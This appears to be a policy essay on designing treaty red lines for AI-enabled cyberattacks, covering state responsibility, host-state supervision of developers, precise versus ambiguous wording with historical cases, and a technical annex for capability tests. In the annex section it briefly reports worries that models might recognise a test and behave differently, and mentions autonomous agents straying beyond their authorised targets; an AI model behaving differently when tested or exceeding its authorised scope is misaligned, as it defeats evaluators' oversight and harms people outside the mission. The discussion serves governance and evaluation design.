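Nayak and colleagues have written a model treaty clause on this subject. A state that authorises an autonomous cyber system would be responsible for harm that the system causes "within the parameters of its deployment authorisation", whether or not a human took part in choosing the target. The state could escape responsibility only by showing both of the following:

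- the system's score for meaningful human control exceeded the required threshold when the state deployed it;
- the harm came from an action outside the system's programmed operational parameters.

It makes sense for the state to carry the burden of proof, since it has the logs. But the clause refers to two sets of limits: the authorisation, which is what officials approved, and the programmed parameters, which are what the software allows. If officials deploy an agent and it damages a hospital, the result depends on whether each set of limits excluded the hospital.

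| Officials authorised the attack on the hospital | The programmed parameters allowed it | Result under the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The state is responsible |
| Yes | No | The state is responsible unless the control score was high enough |
| No | Yes | The clause does not apply |
| No | No | The clause does not apply |

The last two rows leave a serious gap. If officials approve an attack only on an arms factory and the agent spreads to a hospital, the harm was outside the authorisation from the start, so the state doesn't need the escape condition and wouldn't have to show that it had any control over the agent. A government could exploit this by approving a narrow mission on paper and deploying an agent with almost no technical restrictions.

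Nayak and colleagues probably didn't intend this, since they want to prevent states from blaming a machine's autonomy. The victim could still rely on Articles 4 and 7, but the government would argue that the treaty had replaced those general rules with a more lenient one.

The control score is also a weak safeguard. No system in the study reached the threshold for a purely civilian target, so including the hospital in the calculation would close the loophole. But a state would presumably calculate the threshold from its authorised targets, and the threshold for an arms factory is much lower.

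Drafters could fix the clause by deleting the words about authorisation and the escape condition. The state would then be responsible for whatever its agent did. Existing law excuses a state when an irresistible force or unforeseen event makes it impossible to comply, but not if the state caused the situation or accepted the risk of it. A government that releases an autonomous agent into foreign networks has arguably accepted the risk that the agent will stray. A court could still order less compensation if the government had good controls.

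Nayak and colleagues would also require a legislature to approve any autonomous cyber weapon that is permitted to attack civilian targets. A country could adopt that rule without waiting for a treaty. Any of these rules would need a standard of evidence for tracing an attack to a state, which Nayak and colleagues don't propose.

### What a state owes for attacks from its territory

A state can also have duties concerning attacks it neither carries out nor orders. In the 1949 Corfu Channel case, which arose after mines in Albanian waters damaged British warships, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used for acts that violate other states' rights. One of the UN's 2015 cyber norms applies this idea to internationally wrongful acts that use information technology. The 2021 UN expert report explains that a state should take reasonable steps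 to end such activity once it knows of it, but doesn't have to monitor every network. Governments disagree about whether this is a binding rule in cyberspace, and Britain has said that state practice does not yet establish one.

If an agent running on an American company's servers attacked a hospital in Kenya, and Kenya notified the United States, the US government would be expected to have the company stop the agent. It would have had no clear duty to act earlier, such as by requiring tests or an isolated test environment, because it didn't know about an attack. If someone in Brazil downloaded an American open-weight model and used it to attack from there, the duty would fall mainly on Brazil.

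A treaty could close this gap by making each state responsible for supervising its developers in advance. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 already requires states to authorise and continually supervise what private companies do in space, and makes states internationally responsible for it. An AI version could require a host state to license training runs above a certain size, inspect how developers isolate their models, and have the legal power to stop a release. In the Beijing statement, registration is similarly meant to give governments "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models".

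Few governments have such levers now. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined laws, bills, guidance and strategies in places without a frontier developer, including the EU, Britain, Japan, India and Brazil. By 30 July 2026 it had found 127 prohibitions, of which 90 concern what people do with AI, 24 concern what a system can do, and 13 concern outcomes. About half of the prohibitions on use are legally binding, compared with a fifth of those on capability.

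None of the 127 covers offensive cyber capability or specifies a capability threshold. The international debate on red lines is largely about capability, so negotiators would find few national rules to copy. These numbers are limited, though, because the study counted long statutes many times and left out the United States, China and national security rules.

Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty outside the EU for developers to have their models evaluated. Britain's AISI tests only the models that companies choose to submit. It could find that a model crosses a treaty's red line and publish the result, but it couldn't block the release.

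Better national laws would help only to a limited extent. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) argues that middle powers "cannot pre-emptively regulate themselves out of an AI cyber crisis" and would achieve more by coordinating. A duty on states that host AI developers would fall mainly on the United States and China, which also have some of the strongest cyber forces.

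A state that supervises developers has a conflict of interest if it also carries out cyberattacks. In June 2026 Trump signed an order creating a voluntary framework for developers to give the government early access to their models. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency is central to the framework. The NSA protects American systems but also hacks foreign ones, so it might want to keep the zero-days a model finds for its own use. A treaty should therefore require the agency that decides whether a model crosses the red line to be separate from any agency that carries out attacks.

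### Models that nobody controls after release

A company that has published a model's weights can't see who is running it, so a duty to monitor users would achieve nothing. It has to meet its obligations before publication, including testing the model with its refusals removed and good attack software attached.

Someone other than the original developer may make a model dangerous. Suppose a company publishes a model that falls just short of the threshold, and a hobbyist trains it further on exploits and republishes it. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the changes use more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Further training on hacking usually takes far less. A release line should therefore apply to anyone who publishes a version that crosses the threshold, however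 much computing power they used. Few hobbyists could run the necessary tests, so the sites that host models would have to screen uploads.

Once a dangerous model is public, only the people who run it and the states they operate from can prevent attacks. A large campaign by AI agents needs many processors, often rented from a cloud company. A government that learns of an attack launched from its territory can order the company to cut off the customer. This wouldn't stop an attacker who owns the hardware, and it would work only if the victim traced the attack to the right country in time.

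## Precise wording or deliberate ambiguity

Governments that agree on whom a red line binds may still disagree about what it forbids. Negotiators sometimes get past this with constructive ambiguity, leaving the wording vague on purpose so that all sides can accept it. Byers (2021), in *Still agreeing to disagree*, writes that the term is usually credited to Henry Kissinger, and rejects the view that such wording is a "design weakness".

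A red line can be vague about three things:

- the forbidden act, such as whether copying a hospital's records counts;
- the evidence, meaning what someone has to show before others accept that a party crossed the line;
- the response, such as sanctions or a counterattack.

A treaty could define the prohibited act precisely, down to the number of test runs, and still not specify the consequences for a state that breaks the rule.

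### The case for precision

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule fixes in advance what is forbidden, such as driving faster than 75 miles per hour. A standard, such as a ban on driving unreasonably fast, leaves a court to decide afterwards whether someone broke it. In the 1990s Montana required daytime drivers only to keep to a "reasonable and prudent" speed. After police ticketed a man for driving at 85, the state's supreme court struck down the requirement in December 1998 because drivers couldn't know what speed it allowed. The legislature then set numerical limits.

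A ban on AI systems able to cause "serious" losses could leave a developer unsure whether its system is covered, unless the treaty specifies a test. The developer could run that test before release, and other governments could cite the result without first arguing about what "serious" means.

Precision is hard to achieve, though. The World Economic Forum council that asked for clear red lines admitted that some of its own examples weren't clear. For instance, its ban on advising people about weapons of mass destruction is difficult to define because whether advice is effective depends on what the user already knows and intends.

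The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that the choice between rules and standards depends largely on how often a law will apply. Rules take more work to write because someone has to settle the details beforehand, while standards take more work to apply because a court has to settle them in each case. A rule is therefore worth the effort when similar situations keep recurring. By that reasoning, a release line should be a rule, since developers release many models a year and can put them all through the same tests. Attacks that cause a national emergency are rare and vary widely, so a standard is easier to justify for a conduct line.

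Vague limits also attract challengers. *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (Altman, 2015) collects data on every land grab since 1918 in which a state took territory instead of using threats to win a concession. Two-thirds targeted a grey area, either an ambiguous border or an island awkwardly placed between two countries. Seizing such places was less likely to start a war, so states tried it more often.

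The figure covers only places that someone seized, so it doesn't show how many grey areas nobody challenged. Territory also differs from computer networks. But Volt Typhoon fits the pattern, since it spent years inside American infrastructure without clearly breaking the UN's infrastructure norm.

### The case for ambiguity

Some agreements would not exist if their wording had to be precise. After Israeli commandos freed hostages at Entebbe airport in Uganda in 1976, governments negotiated a convention against hostage-taking. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Byers, 2004) describes how developed countries wanted as much freedom as possible to protect their citizens, while developing countries feared invasions disguised as rescues. The 1979 convention neither grants nor denies a right to rescue hostages by force. More than 170 countries have since joined it and cooperate on prosecuting hostage-takers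 despite that disagreement.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* also leaves open the hardest question, which limits to set. When critics complained about this, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who heads the French Center for AI Safety, replied that the organisers had put specific examples in the questions and answers instead of the core text. This probably made it easier to attract supporters who disagree about the limits, but governments still have to decide what those limits are.

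Another argument for ambiguity is that a precise line shows everyone how far they can safely go. In an essay on France's red line against chemical weapons in Syria, the think tank Institut Montaigne notes that an adversary may take such a line as permission for anything below it, including other ways of terrorising civilians.

Iran's nuclear programme is an example of how a government can work around a precise red line. In September 2012 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, drew a red line on a cartoon bomb at the UN. The line marked the point at which Iran would have enough medium-enriched uranium for one bomb after further enrichment, which analysts put at about 240 kilograms. Iran kept its stockpile below that amount, partly by converting some of the uranium to oxide, while it installed thousands more centrifuges. Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, argues that early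 efforts to stop an Iranian bomb focused too much on setting a red line, partly because policymakers prefer tangible indicators. Altman and Miller argue that other nuclear red lines, such as a ban on testing a weapon, also have weaknesses that a government can exploit.

An AI developer could similarly get around a rule covering any model that solved a particular cyber range by releasing one model that finds flaws and another that exploits them. Neither would solve the range alone, but a customer could connect them in an afternoon. A regulator applying a vaguer standard could treat the pair as one system.

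Vague wording can also outlast changes in technology. The American constitution has banned "unreasonable searches" since 1791, and in 2014 the Supreme Court applied the ban to mobile phones. By contrast, a red line based in 2025 on The Last Ones, one of AISI's simulated networks, would have been outdated within about a year.

But many treaties, unlike the constitution, have no court to interpret them. In November 2002, after eight weeks of negotiation, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441, which found Iraq in "material breach" of its disarmament duties and warned of "serious consequences". When the United States and Britain invaded in March 2003, they claimed the Council had authorised the invasion. France and Russia disagreed, and no court had jurisdiction to settle the dispute.

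Byers concludes that the Council's members knew the text would support both readings. In this account, the ambiguity at least postponed the war and limited the damage to the general rules on the use of force, because nobody had to rewrite them. That may have been the best result available to the UN, but similar ambiguity would be a poor result for a red line on cyberattacks, since each government could use its own reading to justify an attack.

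### A clear act and an uncertain response

People are tempted to go right up to a precise red line and to test a vague one. One way to reduce both problems is to define the prohibited act clearly and the response less clearly. Someone who knows exactly where the line is, but not what will happen if they cross it, has more reason to stay well away from it.

On 4 September 1962, President John F. Kennedy warned that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviet Union put offensive missiles in Cuba. He specified the forbidden act but not how the United States would respond. Even the act was less clear than it seemed, because the Soviet government called its missiles defensive.

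Data on economic sanctions offers some support for this approach. Clifton Morgan, Navin Bapat and Valentin Krustev studied threats of sanctions between 1971 and 2000. The threatening government stated specific demands in 74% of cases but specific consequences in only 47%, and threats with specific demands succeeded more often. Clarity may not have caused the success, since governments may be clearest when asking for something easy. The French defence scholar Bruno Tertrais advised in 2014 against leaving both the forbidden act and the response vague.

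The three cases below show what happened when governments left different parts of a red line vague.

| Red line | Forbidden act | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO on cyberattacks, since 2014 | Any cyberattack the allies consider equivalent to an armed attack | The allies decide in each case | Each ally does what it thinks necessary |
| Biden's list for Putin, 2021 | Attacks on 16 sectors, with no public definition of an attack | No agreed procedure | An unspecified cyber response |
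| Obama on Syria, 2012 | Moving or using "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons | No agreed standard | A change in Obama's "calculus" |

Under Article 5 of NATO's founding treaty, an armed attack on one member counts as an attack on all. The allies declared in 2014 that a cyberattack could trigger Article 5, and added in 2021 that a series of smaller attacks might together trigger it. They have never said how much damage would be enough.

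NATO has never invoked Article 5 over a cyberattack. After Iranian hackers disrupted Albania's government services in 2022, Prime Minister Edi Rama considered invoking it but cut diplomatic relations with Iran instead. Ambiguity about which cyberattacks would trigger Article 5 let Albania and its allies avoid a war without breaking a promise. It didn't stop attacks like the one on Albania, and though it may have deterred worse ones, perhaps nobody was planning any.

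NATO's approach is a poor model for a treaty. An alliance may want its adversaries to be unsure where the line is, but the parties to a treaty need to know what they have promised. A developer also can't test a model against a threshold that 32 governments will choose after the attack.

Biden's list was a response to ransomware. In May 2021 a gang's attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down a major American fuel pipeline for several days. In Geneva on 16 June, Biden gave Putin a list of the 16 sectors the United States considers critical infrastructure and said they should be off limits.

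In September a Russian-speaking gang called BlackMatter attacked NEW Cooperative, a grain business in Iowa, and demanded $5.9 million. The company pointed out that food and agriculture was a critical sector. The gang, which claimed to spare critical infrastructure, answered that the company was too small to count. Even a seemingly precise list of sectors left unclear whether every business in a sector was protected, and what Russia had to do about criminals on its territory.

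The list may still have helped for a while. In January 2022 Russia arrested members of another ransomware gang, REvil, at the US government's request, and a US official said one of them was behind the Colonial Pipeline attack. The cooperation ended when Russia invaded Ukraine the next month, so it's impossible to know whether clearer wording would have achieved more.

Obama's red line was vague about quantity. On 20 August 2012 he said it would be crossed if the United States saw "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons being moved or used. Erdem describes the phrase as an off-the-cuff remark in *The trouble with "red lines"*. The following April the White House reported that Syria had probably used sarin on a small scale, but asked for better evidence. In June it concluded that chemical attacks had killed 100 to 150 people, and promised the rebels more support.

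On 21 August 2013 a much larger attack hit Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. The United States put the death toll at more than 1,400. UN inspectors confirmed the use of sarin, but their mandate didn't allow them to say who had used it. Britain's parliament voted against military action, and Obama decided to ask Congress first. In *The Thick Red Line*, Lewis and Tertrais (2017) call the response disorganised, even though the United States, France and Britain had tried to coordinate their warnings.

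The United States did not strike. Under a US-Russian deal, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. That was a substantial achievement, but Syrian forces used sarin again in 2017. *When Redlines Fail* (Altman and Powers, 2022) warns that an adversary can ignore a red line, though it doesn't recommend abandoning them.

The most useful lesson from Syria for a treaty on AI attacks is that the parties should decide in advance who investigates and whether the investigators may name the attacker. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention did not give its inspectors the power to name attackers until June 2018.

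### The specification problem

A precise threshold can also measure the wrong thing. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports this concern from interviews with researchers about AI systems that do AI research. Of the 182 people invited, 25 agreed to take part. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had previously done so, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or for non-profits. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, lasted 40 to 60 minutes each, and combined prepared questions with follow-ups.

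Participants were split on whether red lines were a good idea, and even supporters saw difficulties. A forecasting researcher said of the difficulty in specifying them that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk. People fear "autonomous self-improvement", but it is hard to measure, and a benchmark score that is easy to measure may have little to do with the danger.

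Others worried that a red line set too early could block useful work, and that one set too late would be useless. One researcher expected any near-term threshold to look "pretty silly" in hindsight, because AI might cross it without much happening. Five participants clearly preferred transparency measures, such as mandatory reporting, to rigid thresholds.

The study's sample was small and not random, and one author did most of the coding alone, so it is better evidence of which arguments researchers make than of how many hold each view. It defined a red line as a limit that should trigger "a big response", which is closer to the London statement's thresholds than to a ban.

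The specification problem is less severe for cyberattacks than for AI research. A model that breaks into a realistic copy of a hospital's network has done almost exactly what people fear, whereas a runaway cycle of AI improvement is many steps away from anything testers can observe. In their workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues criticise general benchmarks for showing whether a capability exists but not how likely or harmful its use would be. They welcome AISI's cyber ranges as closer to real conditions.

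A rule against AI systems "able to disable a typical hospital" describes the danger fairly well, but two testers could disagree about what is typical. If the rule names a specific cyber range (a simulated network used for testing), they will agree on the result. However, a model could pass the test because its training data included the solution, and another could fail it but still be able to disable hospitals that use different software.

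The worry about timing also applies to The Last Ones. Someone who had set a red line at a model completing it would have looked alarmist in August 2026, months after a model first did so, and less alarmist in November, once AI-assisted attacks were rising.

### A general ban with a technical annex

Drafters can combine a general prohibition with a detailed annex that is easier to change, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. Its main text bans any toxic chemical unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity suit that purpose. A new nerve agent is therefore illegal as a weapon even before anyone adds it to the annex. The annex lists particular chemicals in three schedules, which determine what members must declare and what inspectors may check.

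Members can change the schedules without ratifying a new treaty:

1. A member proposes a change, and the head of the treaty's secretariat evaluates it.
2. The Executive Council, which has 41 members, makes a recommendation within 90 days.
3. If the Council recommends the change, it passes unless a member objects within another 90 days.
4. If anyone objects, the full membership decides at its next conference.
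5. An approved change takes effect 180 days after the members receive notice of it.

The members first used this procedure to add chemicals after the March 2018 Novichok poisoning in Salisbury, England. The schedules didn't list Novichok nerve agents. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding them, and Russia objected and made its own proposal. The members approved versions of both in November 2019, and the changes took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the poisoning.

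That would be far too slow for AI, given how quickly models' cyber abilities have been growing. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, has a faster method. If its members can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority that includes most developing and most developed countries can tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers. The change normally binds everyone after six months, including those who voted against it.

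The United States and China are unlikely to let other countries outvote them on cyber capability. They might let experts update the technical details if governments kept control of the political choices. An annex could divide the work like this:

| Entry in the annex | What it would specify | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Test networks | Size, software, defences and whether a security team responds | Experts, every six months |
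| Test conditions | Tools, spending limit, number of runs and whether safeguards are off | Experts, every six months |
| Reporting form | Results, failed runs and efforts to draw out the model's full ability | Experts, when needed |
| Pass mark | The success rate at which a model crosses the line | Governments |
| Safeguards | What a developer must do before each kind of release | Governments, on expert advice |
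| Worked examples | Cases that are clearly allowed or clearly forbidden | Governments |

The annex should describe the test networks without publishing them in full, because developers could train models on the answers. The experts would also need several networks in reserve, because models may solve a new one on its first use, as they did with Zero Energy. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop also worried that models might recognise a test and behave differently, and that developers might report only favourable results. The experts should therefore run some tests themselves.

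Frequent updates could also weaken the red line. If experts can loosen the test whenever a popular model is about to cross the line, the line will move with the industry. The treaty could let experts replace a test with an equally strict one but require governments to approve anything more lenient. Exemptions for research also belong in the treaty's annex, where governments could correct a mistake faster than Wassenaar's members did.

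The chemical weapons treaty's general ban depends on purpose, which is hard to apply to a hacking model because the model has no fixed purpose until someone uses it. The general prohibition would therefore work better if it banned launching serious attacks, while the annex set precise rules for testing and release. A company that passed every test could still break the prohibition by launching such an attack, and the prohibition would cover new methods of attack before experts had written tests for them.

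### The same words for different practices

Ambiguity is most dangerous when the parties don't realise that they disagree. Jiang requested a shared Chinese and American definition of "meaningful human control" out of fear of such a misunderstanding. Both governments have reasons to read a vague term in their own favour. The News International reports that Trump has warned that broad restraints could give China an advantage, and that Beijing sees many American technology controls as attempts to preserve American dominance.

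Translation can add to the difficulty. After the 1967 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Security Council Resolution 242 called for Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". The French version refers to "the" occupied territories, which suggests all of them. Diplomats have argued about the difference ever since. Byers treats it as intentional, because some delegates would accept only the English text and others only the French.

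Before signing a red line on AI cyberattacks, governments could each judge the same set of hypothetical cases. For example, an agent enters a foreign network that its operator never named, then waits for approval before damaging anything. One government might say a human was in control because nothing was damaged without approval. Another might say control ended when the agent entered the network. Hypothetical cases would reveal less about secret operations than real ones, but a government could still give answers it didn't intend to follow.

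If the answers differed, the negotiators could change the wording or knowingly leave the point open. An open point should have a review date. When members of the World Trade Organization couldn't agree on whether countries may exclude plants from patents, they adopted a contradictory clause and promised to review it after four years. For AI, one year would be more sensible. Byers cautions that such a review may favour whichever side the rest of the treaty supports, so a government that accepts vague wording on human control should examine the clauses around it.
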